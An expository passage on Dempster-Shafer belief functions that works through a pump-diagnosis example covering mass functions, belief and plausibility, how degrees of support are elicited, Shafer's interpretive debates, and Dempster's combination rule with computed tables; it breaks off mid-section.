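# Dempster-Shafer belief functions for deciding between two diagnoses: support functions, Dempster's rule and its known failures

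## Representing belief and ignorance about a machine that may be working or malfunctioning

Dempster-Shafer theory, or the theory of belief functions, is a mathematical method for stating how strongly evidence supports each possible answer to a question and for combining separate pieces of evidence. The Harvard statistician Arthur Dempster worked out the mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer, then at Princeton, turned it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to the theory of belief functions*, lists medicine, defence, finance and climate among its current applications. The theory differs from ordinary probability in that the support for a statement and the support for its negation may add up to less than one, with the remainder supporting neither.

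Suppose a pump is either working or malfunctioning, and we have three reports about it. A vibration sensor supports "malfunctioning" to degree 0.6, an inspector supports "malfunctioning" to degree 0.5, and the pump's own self-test supports "working" to degree 0.7. These degrees come from judgements about how far to trust each source, and we take them as given for now.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

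The analysis starts with a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. Shafer called this list the frame of discernment, or frame for short. For the pump it is {W, M}, with W for working and M for malfunctioning.

Someone has to choose the frame, and that choice limits which distinctions the evidence can support. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, gives the example of Sherlock Holmes investigating a burglary. If the clues suggest an inside job, his frame must distinguish insiders from outsiders. Likewise, a vibration pattern typical of a worn bearing counts only as support for M on the frame {W, M}, because that frame doesn't distinguish a worn bearing from other malfunctions.

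A mass function represents each piece of evidence by dividing a total mass of 1 among the non-empty subsets of the frame. The mass on a set is the share committed to exactly that set and to no smaller one. Since {W, M} has three non-empty subsets, a mass function for the pump consists of three numbers: m(W), m(M) and the uncommitted mass, m({W, M}). The sensor's report is (0, 0.6, 0.4) in that order, the inspector's is (0, 0.5, 0.5) and the self-test's is (0.7, 0, 0.3).

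The sensor's 0.4 reflects only the possibility that its reading is uninformative. It is not support for "working", because the reading gives no reason to think that the pump works.

Two further quantities follow from the masses. The belief in a set A is the total mass on sets that imply A, and the plausibility of A is whatever the evidence against A leaves over:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all non-empty B contained in A

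Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not-A)

On the pump's frame these reduce to Bel(M) = m(M) and Pl(M) = 1 − m(W) = m(M) + m({W, M}), and the same holds with W and M exchanged. The sensor alone therefore gives Bel(M) = 0.6 and Pl(M) = 1, with Bel(W) = 0 and Pl(W) = 0.4. Pichon describes belief as the probability that the evidence implies the statement, and plausibility as the probability that the statement is consistent with the evidence. For either answer, plausibility exceeds belief by the uncommitted mass. Belief in the whole frame is always 1 because we assume the frame contains the truth.

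The three masses determine every belief and plausibility, and they can be recovered from the beliefs, since m(W) = Bel(W), m(M) = Bel(M), and the uncommitted mass is 1 − Bel(W) − Bel(M). Because the masses add up to 1, only two are free. *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians* (Dempster, 2007) presents the whole theory through such triples. Every assertion has a probability p "for" it, a probability q "against" it and a probability r of "don't know", with p + q + r = 1. For the assertion that the pump is malfunctioning, p is m(M), q is m(W) and r is m({W, M}).

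*The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, a chapter on medical diagnosis, uses a larger frame of four causes of jaundice: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and pancreatic cancer. That frame has fifteen non-empty subsets. A test that points to a problem inside the liver can put mass on the pair {hepatitis, cirrhosis} without dividing it between the two diseases. A frame with only two answers has no such intermediate subset, so mass that does not go to a single answer goes to the whole frame, where it supports neither.

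### No evidence and even odds

Three people have different evidence about the pump. The first knows only that it exists. The second knows that it came from a batch in which exactly half the pumps malfunction. The third knows nothing about the batch but has heard a faint noise that slightly suggests a fault.

| State of the evidence | m(W) | m(M) | m({W, M}) | Bel(W) | Pl(W) | Bel(M) | Pl(M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
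| No evidence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Even probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weak support for a fault | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

The person who knows the batch gives 0.5 as the ordinary probability of malfunction. The person with no evidence has no reason to lean either way, so the only even-handed answer is also 0.5. The two answers are identical, even though only the first is based on exact knowledge.

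The probabilities of W and M must add up to 1, so a probability distribution on two answers has one free number, while a mass function has two. One number can record which answer the evidence favors, but not also how much evidence there is. Curley (2007), in *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*, similarly distinguishes likelihoods, which capture the balance of the evidence, from support, which captures its weight.

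The faint noise raises a similar problem. A probability of 0.3 for a fault forces a probability of 0.7 for "working", so the pump looks probably fine even though the only clue points to a fault. The masses (0, 0.3, 0.7) avoid this because they assign nothing to "working" and leave 0.7 uncommitted.

A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty by probabilities, can reasonably reply that the two people who say 0.5 will react differently to further pumps from the batch. If the next twenty all malfunction, the person who started with no evidence should change their mind about this pump, while the person who knows the proportion should hardly change theirs. A probability distribution over the batch's fault rate represents this difference, although both people still assign 0.5 to this pump before seeing the others. But this richer model needs probabilities of its own, and a person with no evidence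 has nothing to base them on.

A probability of 0.5 is also not clearly even-handed. If an engineer splits "malfunctioning" into "worn bearing" and "leaking seal", treating the three answers equally gives each a probability of one third. The probability of malfunction then rises from one half to two thirds, although no one has learned anything about the pump. A Bayesian can keep it at one half, but must then explain why the coarser list deserves the equal treatment. The mass function for no evidence avoids this problem because it puts all the mass on the whole frame both before and after the split, so the belief in a malfunction stays at 0.

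Two special cases come up often in the theory. A simple support function gives degree of support s to one hypothesis and leaves 1 − s uncommitted. Shafer (1981), in *Constructive Probability*, recommends it when the meaning of the evidence is clear and only its reliability is in doubt. The faint noise and all three reports on the pump have this form, and having no evidence is the case s = 0. A Bayesian mass function puts all its mass on single answers, so belief and plausibility both equal an ordinary probability. The theory therefore includes probability distributions as a special case.

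Each possible mass function for the pump corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners represent total ignorance, certainty of W and certainty of M. Simple support functions lie along the two edges that meet at the ignorance corner, and Bayesian mass functions lie along the opposite edge. The two families share only the two certainty corners. A mass function with three positive masses, such as (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), lies in the interior and belongs to neither family.

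### From upper and lower probabilities to degrees of belief

The theory grew out of R. A. Fisher's "fiducial" argument, which was supposed to yield probabilities for an unknown quantity from observations alone, without the prior probabilities that Bayesian inference needs. Few statisticians accepted the argument. Dempster tried to find out which parts of it could be saved, and published the result in 1967 as *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*.

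The title describes a mapping from each point of a space with known probabilities to a set of answers in the space of interest. For the sensor, the first space has two points, "the reading is trustworthy" with probability 0.6 and "the reading is not trustworthy" with probability 0.4. The first point maps to {M}. The second maps to {W, M}, because an untrustworthy reading rules nothing out. The probability of M is therefore at least 0.6 and at most 1. Dempster called these bounds the lower and upper probabilities of M, which are older names for Bel(M) and Pl(M) from the previous pages.

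Shafer began studying Dempster's articles intensively in the summer of 1971. He recalls that he found the usual rules of probability convincing for frequencies and objective chances but not for degrees of belief, and that he wondered why Dempster's calculus should not also be used for non-statistical evidence. In his doctoral dissertation, he renamed Dempster's lower probabilities "degrees of belief". His book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, followed in 1976. It started as an article about a conjecture on weights of evidence and grew because so much had to be explained first. Readers largely ignored the conjecture and took up the introductory chapters. In the foreword to a later collection of papers on the theory, Shafer judged that his most influential contributions had been simplifications. J. A. Barnett coined the name "Dempster-Shafer" in 1981.

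### Why Shafer denies that belief is a lower bound

The term "lower probability" suggests a lower bound on a true probability. The sensor's report would then mean that the pump has a definite but unknown probability of malfunctioning, between 0.6 and 1. Many people still read belief functions this way. Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat (1992), in *Understanding Evidential Reasoning*, defend a version of this reading, in which the theory represents ignorance by intervals of possible probability values. Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, was disappointed to find the question still open. He had chosen the name "belief function" to prevent people from interpreting the values as bounds.

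He accepts that every belief function has a family of probability distributions that give each set at least its degree of belief, and that the lowest probability the family gives a set is exactly its Bel. He disputes whether this family means anything. For the sensor, the family comes from dividing the uncommitted 0.4 between W and M in any proportion, so P(M) ranges from 0.6 to 1.

Shafer argued in 1981 that a degree of belief gets its meaning from a comparison. Assigning a number means judging that the evidence resembles a standard example involving chance, and different theories use different examples. A Bayesian compares the evidence to a game in which chance determines the truth and the odds are known. Someone who works with lower probabilities compares it to such a game with the odds only partly known. In the standard example for a belief function, chance determines what a message means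 or whether to trust it, but it does not determine the truth. The sensor's 0.6 therefore describes the reading. The model includes no probability that the pump is malfunctioning, so 0.6 cannot be a lower bound on one. Dempster agrees that "true probabilities nowhere appear in the theory" and regrets that his original vocabulary invites this confusion.

The later reply adds an example in which Betty tells Shafer that a tree has fallen on his car. Witnesses like Betty have been reliable 90% of the time, so he believes her to degree 0.9. None of the earlier witnesses mentioned a tree, so the 90% is how often they were reliable on all sorts of other subjects, not how often trees fall. One could invent a long run of witnesses who all report a tree on the car and are right at some unknown rate of at least 90%, but that run would have nothing to do with Shafer's evidence. He concludes that the family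 of distributions is a mathematical construct "with no conceptual significance".

If the pump sensor's report is treated as a lower bound, the probability of malfunction is at least 0.6. If the self-test's report is treated the same way, the probability that the pump is working is at least 0.7, so the probability of malfunction is at most 0.3. No probability satisfies both bounds. If the reports are instead treated as having limited reliability, they are compatible and imply only that the two sources cannot both be right this time. Treating reports as bounds also causes difficulty when they agree. Lower bounds of 0.6 and 0.5 on the probability of malfunction give a combined lower bound of only 0.6, whereas Dempster's rule for combining independent reports raises the belief in a malfunction to 0.8.

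A defender of bounds can answer that each bound holds only given its own source's evidence. That removes the contradiction, but it leaves bounds on two different conditional probabilities, which do not by themselves determine the probability given both reports. Going further requires a joint probability model for the sources, their reports and the truth. Ruspini and his colleagues have such a model, but Shafer objects that most of its probabilities are fictional.

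A numerical example gives a more direct reason to doubt that 0.6 is a floor on the probability of a malfunction. Suppose that 5% of pumps malfunction, that the sensor is trustworthy 60% of the time whatever the state of the pump, and that when untrustworthy it shows a fault at random half the time. The sensor then shows a fault in 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 23% of all cases. In 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 4% of all cases, it shows a fault and the pump is malfunctioning. The probability of a malfunction given a fault reading is therefore 0.04/0.23, or about 0.17, which is far below 0.6. It is this low because most pumps are sound, so a fault reading is itself evidence that the sensor is untrustworthy.

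*Belief in Belief Functions* (Laskey, 2013; first presented at a conference in 1987) explains that the difference arises because a belief function does not condition on the parts of the evidence for which nobody has specified probabilities. The 0.6 is the sensor's reliability before considering how surprising its reading is.

Shafer defends leaving that step out by arguing that the missing probabilities often do not exist. A base rate needs a correct reference class, and the pump belongs to several, such as pumps of its model, pumps of its age and pumps on the same site. Each class may have a different fault rate, and Shafer sees no guarantee that any of them is right.

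## Building a support function from a judgement about evidence

The theory does not supply the degrees of support for the pump (0.6, 0.5 and 0.7), so people have to judge them. Shafer models such a judgement on the case of a witness who may or may not be reliable.

### The witness and the sensor

Betty, who told Shafer that a tree had fallen on his car, is reliable with probability 0.9 and unreliable with probability 0.1. These are ordinary probabilities about Betty. The question of interest is about the car, and its frame is {fell, did not fall}. Her statement connects the two. If she is reliable, the tree fell. If she is unreliable, it may or may not have fallen, because an unreliable person can still happen to be right. Shafer writes this connection as a mapping, Γ, from Betty's possible conditions to sets of answers:

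Γ(reliable) = {fell}

Γ(unreliable) = {fell, did not fall}

The probability of each condition becomes mass on the set that condition maps to, so {fell} receives 0.9 and the whole frame receives 0.1. The belief that the tree fell is then 0.9, and the belief that it did not is 0. Shafer (2016), in *Probability judgement*, warns against reading this zero as a zero probability. Betty has given him no reason to believe that nothing fell on the car, but he is not certain that something did, and the plausibility of "did not fall" is still 0.1.

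The result depends on what "unreliable" means. If an unreliable Betty always said the opposite of the truth, Γ(unreliable) would be {did not fall}, and the masses would be 0.9 and 0.1, with no mass uncommitted. But a liar's testimony can still produce a simple support function if it bears on the question only indirectly. Shafer borrows an example from the eighteenth-century mathematician J. H. Lambert that can be adapted to the pump. Suppose every pump with a cracked impeller malfunctions, and a device reports that this pump's impeller is cracked. The device is accurate with chance 0.6 and otherwise reports the opposite of the truth. If it is accurate, the pump malfunctions. If not, the impeller is intact, and the pump may work or may have some other fault. The report therefore supports M to degree 0.6 and W to degree 0.

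The vibration sensor's mapping has the same form, with Γ(trustworthy) = {M} and Γ(untrustworthy) = {W, M}. If the sensor had shown normal vibration, and that reading had deserved the same trust, Γ(trustworthy) would have been {W}. The probabilities would still have been 0.6 and 0.4, because they describe the source and only the mapping depends on what it reported. If an engineer had already opened the pump and found no fault, a fault reading from the sensor would rule out "trustworthy". "Untrustworthy" would then have probability 1, and the reading would support neither diagnosis.

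### Three ways to get the number

The simplest source is a record of past reliability, like the 90% for witnesses such as Betty. For other kinds of evidence, Shafer suggests looking back at items that had "the same claim on my credence", such as a handshake, a well-kept financial ledger or a vivid memory.

The degree of support should be the probability that the sensor is trustworthy, but it is easy to use the sensor's accuracy by mistake. Suppose the sensor is trustworthy 60% of the time and is right by luck half the rest of the time. Its accuracy is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. An engineer who takes the 80% from a maintenance log as the degree of support counts the lucky hits as evidence. Recovering the 60% from the 80% requires knowing, or assuming, how often an untrustworthy sensor is right.

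Often there is no record at all, and someone has to answer a direct question about how much belief the evidence warrants. Shafer (1981), in *Two Theories of Probability*, does this for his own house, where he wanted to know whether the section with the concrete floor was older than the section with the oak floor. He judged five pieces of evidence separately:

- The partition between the sections was probably once the outside wall (0.8).
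- It appeared to rest on the concrete floor (0.98).
- The footing under the oak floor looked too slight for an outside wall (0.5).
- Stubs of lumber in the attic suggested an old roof over the concrete section alone (0.8).
- An elderly neighbour hesitantly recalled that the building had been a quarry office, where an oak floor would be out of place (0.08).

None of these numbers is a frequency. Shafer calls the first 0.8 "conservative but reasonable", but says it does not mean that builders replace the original wall in 20% of enlargements, a figure he would guess is much lower. He considers explaining the 0.98 by saying that at least 98% of "such perceptions" must be right, but dismisses this as "only a strained metaphor". The dismissal fits poorly with his later advice to place evidence in a class of similar past items. That advice seems sound for a sensor with a service history, but much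 less so for a look at one floor.

In the direct method, the inspector judges how far the evidence, on its own, justifies believing that the pump is malfunctioning, and how far it justifies believing that the pump is working. The two numbers can add up to at most 1, and the remainder is uncommitted. The inspector's numbers were 0.5 and 0. An inspector who heard a grinding noise but also saw a normal flow rate might give 0.5 and 0.2, so the masses would be (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) in the order W, M, uncommitted. Shafer would rather treat the noise and the flow rate as two items, each with its own simple support function, because evidence is easier to judge when it supports only one conclusion.

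When a test has known error rates, a formula can supply the number. The likelihood ratio, LR, is the probability of the reading if the pump is malfunctioning divided by its probability if the pump is working. A test that shows a fault in 95% of malfunctioning pumps and 5% of working ones has a ratio of 19 for a fault reading. Shafer describes a method that makes the plausibility of each answer proportional to its likelihood and uses a "consonant" belief function, one whose masses all lie on nested sets. On two answers, consonance means that the better-supported answer keeps a plausibility of 1. It follows that

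Pl(M) = 1

Pl(W) = 1/LR

s = Bel(M) = 1 − Pl(W) = 1 − 1/LR

A ratio of 19 gives s = 0.947 and leaves 0.053 uncommitted. A ratio of 2.5 gives the sensor's 0.6. A sensor would have that ratio if it showed a fault in half of malfunctioning pumps and a fifth of working ones. If the same sensor shows no fault, the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 in favour of "working", and the support for W is only 0.375, a difference that a single "reliability" for both readings would hide.

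More than one set of masses satisfies proportionality. For example, the Bayesian masses (0.05, 0.95, 0) also have plausibilities in the ratio 19 to 1. Requiring consonance as well turns the error rates into a simple support function.

The formula and the witness model can also give different values for the same instrument. The earlier sensor, which is trustworthy 60% of the time and otherwise shows a fault at random half the time, shows a fault in 0.6 + 0.2 = 80% of malfunctioning pumps and 20% of working ones. The ratio is 4, so s is 0.75, whereas the witness model gives 0.6. The formula gives more support because it accounts for how often an untrustworthy sensor shows no fault. If an untrustworthy sensor always showed a fault, the ratio would be 1/0.4 = 2.5 and both methods would give 0.6. The witness model therefore suits sources like Betty, where nobody can say what an unreliable witness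 would have told us, but it discards information when an instrument's error rates have been measured. Neither method accounts for how common malfunctions are, which matters a good deal when deciding whether to repair the pump.

### Weight of evidence as a scale

Degrees of support bunch up near 1, where few of us can judge the difference between 0.95 and 0.99. In his 1976 book, Shafer proposed judging evidence on a different scale, the weight of evidence, which for a simple support function with degree of support s is −ln(1 − s). To combine independent reports that support the same hypothesis, one adds their weights. Shafer suggested statistical likelihoods as the standard for the scale, and under this formula the weight is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

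| Evidence | Degree of support, s | Weight, −ln(1 − s) | Matching likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector, for M | 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Vibration sensor, for M | 0.6 | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| Self-test, for W | 0.7 | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| Betty, for "fell" | 0.9 | 2.30 | 10 |
| Test with 5% errors each way, for M | 0.947 | 2.94 | 19 |

The evidence from the sensor and the inspector has a combined weight of 1.61, which corresponds to a support of 0.8. Raising support from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles the weight, so it takes a second witness as good as Betty. Weights let a person judge how many inspectors like this one it would take to match the test. The ratio of their weights, 2.94/0.69, is a little over 4, so it would take between four and five inspectors, provided their errors are unrelated.

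Shafer later moved away from weights as the starting point. He says that he wanted belief functions to draw more directly on frequencies, and that people are often willing to compare other evidence to frequencies anyway.

### What "I am 40% sure" leaves open

Suppose a technician listens to the pump and says, "I am 40% sure it is faulty." This could mean two things:

- The noise gives some reason to suspect a fault and no reason to think the pump works. The masses are (0, 0.4, 0.6).
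- Of pumps that make this noise, 40% are faulty and 60% are fine. The masses are (0.6, 0.4, 0).

Belief in a fault is 0.4 on both readings, but the plausibility of a fault is 1 on the first and 0.4 on the second. The difference grows when other reports come in, because only the second reading includes support for "working" that can offset them.

Asking the technician "What reason do you have to think the pump is working?" distinguishes the two readings. If the answer is "none, I just can't tell much from a noise", the 0.6 is uncommitted. If the answer is "most pumps that sound like this turn out fine", the 0.6 goes on W. If the technician has only a weak reason, such as a normal flow rate, part of the 0.6 goes on W and the rest stays uncommitted. Asking for a more precise figure than 40% does not help, because the technician could give one on either reading.

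### Tests with students and auditors

Curley has published a full script for eliciting masses. To address this ambiguity, it explains that people who put 0.4 on one suspect because of the evidence may withhold the other 0.6 by assigning it to the set of all suspects. It also contrasts two cases that would get the same probabilities. In one, the evidence proves that one of four suspects is guilty but does not distinguish among them, so all the mass goes to the set of four. In the other, the evidence supports each of the four individually to degree 0.25.

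Curley tried the script on 66 graduate students from outside law. After seven worked examples and a practice case about a stolen car, they read about a murder with seven suspects and assessed 18 pieces of evidence one at a time, followed by pairs and triples. For each item they wrote down which sets of suspects it implicated and then divided a total of 1 among those sets. Of the 1,188 responses to single items, 95% put mass only on the set that the item was designed to implicate or on the set of all suspects. An earlier experiment with cruder training, reported in *Using belief functions to represent degrees of belief* (Curley and Golden, 1994), had also shown that people could learn the method, but the comparable figure was only 59%. Curley's students committed more of their belief as evidence accumulated, with the average uncommitted mass falling from 0.53 for single items to 0.32 for pairs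 and 0.20 for triples.

The 95% is a check on the sets and is little help in judging the numbers. The average numbers fell in a sensible order, from 0.83 for a matching blood type down to 0.21 for a missing baseball that a fan might have taken. But individual students disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 0.28 around the average of 0.64 for a partial fingerprint that might match, and 0.30 around the average of 0.43 for cigarette ashes. Nobody can say which students were right, because the crime was invented and the instructions told students that no answer was right or wrong.

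Curley asked for masses because dividing up a whole resembles giving probabilities, and notes that other researchers have asked for beliefs instead. Which works better in general is an open question, but the choice hardly matters for the pump because, with only two answers, the mass on M equals the belief in M.

Fukukawa and Mock compared masses with probabilities directly in *Auditors' Evidence Evaluation and Aggregation Using Beliefs and Probabilities*. Their subjects were 48 practising auditors from the large Japanese firms, who averaged 9.6 years of experience. The auditors assessed three claims about customers' debts to a fictional manufacturer: that the debts existed, that the company had valued them properly and that it had recorded them accurately. One group gave three masses for each claim (true, false and uncommitted), and the other gave two probabilities.

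Before seeing any audit evidence, the probability group gave an average probability of 0.450 that the first claim was false. The other group's average belief that it was false was only 0.184, with 0.196 for true and 0.62 uncommitted. The second group's answers suggest that the auditors mostly had no grounds for believing the claim either true or false, but a manager who saw only the 0.450 might think they had serious grounds for suspicion.

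For the claim about valuation, the auditors received deliberately mixed evidence. The average probability that the claim was false barely moved, from 0.478 to 0.467. In the group that gave masses, support for "false" rose from 0.200 to 0.312, support for "true" rose from 0.144 to 0.252, and the uncommitted mass fell from 0.656 to 0.436. These auditors had gained evidence for both sides, which a single probability cannot show.

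The format otherwise made little difference. Once Fukukawa and Mock converted the masses to probabilities, they found no significant difference in how strong the two groups took the evidence to be. For the claim about accuracy, 80% of the mass group and 50% of the probability group took the evidence as confirming, as the researchers had intended, but with so few auditors the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08). Both groups also did badly at combining the claims. The overall accounts were correct only if all three claims were true, and multiplying the mass group's converted probabilities gave 0.261, whereas the same auditors directly estimated 0.674. The researchers acknowledge that the claims may not have been independent, in which case multiplication is the wrong standard. Even so, a gap that large is a reason to ask people about one piece of evidence at a time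 and use a rule to combine their answers.

### Discounting a source

Sometimes a source supplies a mass function and we then find a reason to trust the source less. Discounting multiplies each committed mass by a reliability α, between 0 and 1, and moves the remainder to the whole frame:

m′(W) = α m(W)

m′(M) = α m(M)

m′({W, M}) = 1 − α + α m({W, M})

Suppose we based the self-test's 0.7 for "working" on the assumption that the software is up to date, and we are 80% sure that it is. Multiplying 0.7 by 0.8 changes the masses from (0.7, 0, 0.3) to (0.56, 0, 0.44). The mass on M stays at 0, because doubt about a self-test that found no fault is not evidence of a fault.

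Shafer calculated the neighbour's 0.08 in the house example the same way. He gave the testimony a credence of 0.2 and the reasoning from "quarry office" to "concrete first" a credence of 0.4, and multiplied them.

A discount factor should cover only doubts that the original number left out. The sensor's 0.6 already includes doubt about the sensor, so multiplying it by 0.6 again "because the sensor is only 60% reliable" would count the same doubt twice. Discounting is also unsuitable for a source that is usually wrong. Such a source is informative, and its reports should be treated as evidence for the opposite answer.

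### Are the numbers discovered or constructed?

Shafer argues that people construct degrees of belief when they compare their evidence to standard examples, and don't already have a number such as 0.6 in mind. For a simple support function, the standard examples are witnesses with different probabilities of being reliable.

For more complicated evidence, Shafer uses a coded message. Someone picks a code at random from a known list, encodes a true message with it and sends us the result. We try every code on the list, and each gives a statement about the answer. The mass on a set is the total chance of the codes that decode to it. Suppose a smudged entry in the pump's log reads "sound" under codes with total chance 0.2, "faulty" under codes with total chance 0.5 and "not yet inspected" under the remaining codes, with total chance 0.3. The masses are (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Shafer admits that real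 evidence is almost never a coded message, but points out that the Bayesian's game with known odds is rarely realistic either.

In a 1978 review of Shafer's book, the philosopher Peter Williams asked what a degree of belief means if it has no consequences for behaviour. Bayesians can answer in terms of bets. If someone must take either side of any bet at their stated odds, and those odds break the rules of probability, they are open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. A looser scheme, in which people need only offer one side of each bet, leads to "lower probabilities". Shafer concedes that no betting scheme seems to lead to exactly the class of belief functions, but he doubts that setting odds is the main purpose of judging evidence. He argues that people first want to understand their situation, and often don't know what they want until they do.

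Shafer does offer a weaker link to betting. On his account, constructing a belief function means judging that the evidence resembles a chance model in which betting on a statement at a rate equal to its degree of belief would at least break even in the long run. The pump sensor, which is trustworthy 60% of the time and random otherwise, shows how much this depends on the model. Someone who pays 0.6 for a bet that returns 1 if the sensor is right, whatever it shows, wins 80% of the time and makes a profit. But with the earlier fault rate of 5%, a fault reading is right only about 17% of the time, so someone who bets only on fault readings loses heavily. Shafer requires the choice of bets to be independent of the truth and of the chance element in the model. Waiting for fault readings violates this condition, because the sensor is trustworthy in only 13% of the cases where it shows a fault.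 The condition therefore also fails for an engineer who must decide what to do about a fault reading.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and critic of the theory, objects that we should want the probability that the pump is malfunctioning, not the probability that the evidence proves it. Shafer claims only that the probability of a malfunction is sometimes unavailable, not that the probability of proof is better. This defence is reasonable when the evidence is a hesitant neighbour's memory of a quarry, but much weaker when the pump belongs to a large fleet with good repair records.

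Philippe Smets, who developed his own version of the theory, took the opposite view and wanted to separate belief functions from probability entirely. Shafer replies that the mathematics can be developed without probability, but that people who use it need a standard example to understand what a degree of belief of 0.6 means.

This makes it hard to say when one method of judgement is better than another. Shafer's test is to compare complete analyses of real problems and see which method gives more insight across many of them. He did this for his house, and reports that the five support numbers combine to a belief of 0.98 that the concrete section was built first. His Bayesian analysis starts from prior probabilities for seven possible building histories, adds guesses (for example, that the attic stubs were 100 times more likely under some histories than others), and also gives 0.98.

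## How Dempster's rule combines the reports

Once we have judged the sensor, the inspector and the self-test separately, Dempster's rule merges their mass functions into one. It assumes independent evidence, meaning that the sources' errors are unrelated. The rule takes two mass functions on the same frame, m₁ and m₂, and works in four steps:

1. Multiply every mass in m₁ by every mass in m₂.
2. Give each product to the intersection of the two sets, which contains the answers they have in common.
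3. Drop the products of pairs that have no answer in common. Their total is the conflict mass, k.
4. Divide the remaining products by 1 − k, so that they add up to 1 again.

In symbols, for any non-empty set A:

k = the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs B, C with no answer in common

m(A) = the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs B, C whose intersection is A, divided by 1 − k

Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, illustrates the rule with a murder that Peter, John or Mary committed. A witness's testimony points to Peter or John if the witness was sober, which has probability 0.8. A blond hair points to John or Mary if someone had cleaned the room before the crime, which has probability 0.6. Both conditions hold with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If they do, the killer must be John, so the set {John} receives 0.48, although neither piece of evidence singled him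 out.

If Mary is the only blond suspect, the same 0.48 is assigned to a contradiction, because the killer can't be both Mary and one of the two men. The rule drops this product on the grounds that the two conditions can't both have held. If every product is assigned to a contradiction, k is 1 and the rule gives no answer.

For the pump, let w be a source's mass on W, f its mass on M (f for "faulty") and u its uncommitted mass. Two sources then produce nine products:

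| | Second source: W (w₂) | Second source: M (f₂) | Second source: {W, M} (u₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First source: W (w₁)** | W: w₁w₂ | contradiction: w₁f₂ | W: w₁u₂ |
| **First source: M (f₁)** | contradiction: f₁w₂ | M: f₁f₂ | M: f₁u₂ |
| **First source: {W, M} (u₁)** | W: u₁w₂ | M: u₁f₂ | {W, M}: u₁u₂ |

Collecting the cells gives the rule for two answers:

k = w₁f₂ + f₁w₂

m(W) = (w₁w₂ + w₁u₂ + u₁w₂)/(1 − k)

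m(M) = (f₁f₂ + f₁u₂ + u₁f₂)/(1 − k)

m({W, M}) = u₁u₂/(1 − k)

### The three reports on the pump

The sensor's masses are (0, 0.6, 0.4) and the inspector's are (0, 0.5, 0.5). Neither report supports "working", so k is 0. The mass on M is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the uncommitted mass is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A quicker way to get 0.8 is to compute 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, since the reports fail to support M only if both sources are untrustworthy.

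When we add the self-test and leave out the rows and columns with zero mass, the table becomes:

| | Self-test: W (0.7) | Self-test: {W, M} (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensor and inspector: M (0.8)** | contradiction: 0.56 | M: 0.24 |
| **Sensor and inspector: {W, M} (0.2)** | W: 0.14 | {W, M}: 0.06 |

The conflict mass is 0.56, so we divide the other three products by 0.44.

| Reports combined | Bel(W) | Bel(M) | Uncommitted | Pl(W) | Pl(M) |
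|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Sensor and inspector | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| All three | 0.318 | 0.545 | 0.136 | 0.455 | 0.682 |

A malfunction is still the better-supported answer, but the self-test has lowered the belief in it from 0.8 to 0.545. Without the division by 0.44, the belief would be 0.24.

*The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, a chapter by Jean Gordon and Edward Shortliffe, uses the same figures in a case of jaundice. One observation supports hepatitis to degree 0.8, another counts against hepatitis to degree 0.7, and a third supports {hepatitis, cirrhosis} to degree 0.6. The combined belief is again 0.545 in hepatitis and 0.318 in "not hepatitis". The third observation changes neither number and only makes the rest more specific, for example by moving 60% of the 0.318 to cirrhosis. A doctor interested only in hepatitis could therefore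 have used a frame with two answers. That frame would be inadequate if a further test counted against cirrhosis, because it could not represent the support that this test and the third observation would together give to hepatitis.

### Agreeing and opposing reports

When two simple support functions of degrees s₁ and s₂ support the same answer, there is no conflict, and the uncommitted masses multiply:

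s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) = s₁ + s₂ − s₁s₂

Taking logarithms shows why weights of evidence add:

−ln(1 − s) = −ln(1 − s₁) − ln(1 − s₂)

Now suppose that one report supports M to degree s and another supports W to degree t. The conflict mass is st, and the rule gives

Bel(M) = s(1 − t)/(1 − st)

Bel(W) = t(1 − s)/(1 − st)

m({W, M}) = (1 − s)(1 − t)/(1 − st)

The opposing report multiplies the support for M by (1 − t)/(1 − st), which is never more than 1 because st is at most t. For the pump, this factor is 0.3/0.44 = 0.682. Adding the first and third formulas shows that the factor is also the combined plausibility of M, so Bel(M) = s × Pl(M). Both diagnoses lose support unless one of them was certain to begin with. If s is 1, Bel(M) stays at 1 for every t less than 1.

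If two opposing reports both have degree s, each answer ends up with belief s/(1 + s). Two opposing reports of degree 0.5 leave a third of the mass on W, a third on M and a third uncommitted. With opposing reports of degree 0.9, each answer has belief 0.474 and only 0.053 is uncommitted, which is close to an even probability and far from the mass function for no evidence.

No new report can increase the uncommitted mass, however much it conflicts with the earlier ones. Every contradictory product contains a mass that the new report commits to one answer, so k is at most 1 − u₂. The combined uncommitted mass, u₁u₂/(1 − k), is therefore at most u₁. The pump's uncommitted mass falls from 0.2 to 0.136 when the self-test is added, although the self-test contradicts both other reports.

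### Ratios of plausibility and the order of reports

Adding up the cells for M and for {W, M} in the three-by-three table, and dividing by 1 − k, gives

Pl(M) = (f₁ + u₁)(f₂ + u₂)/(1 − k) = Pl₁(M) × Pl₂(M)/(1 − k)

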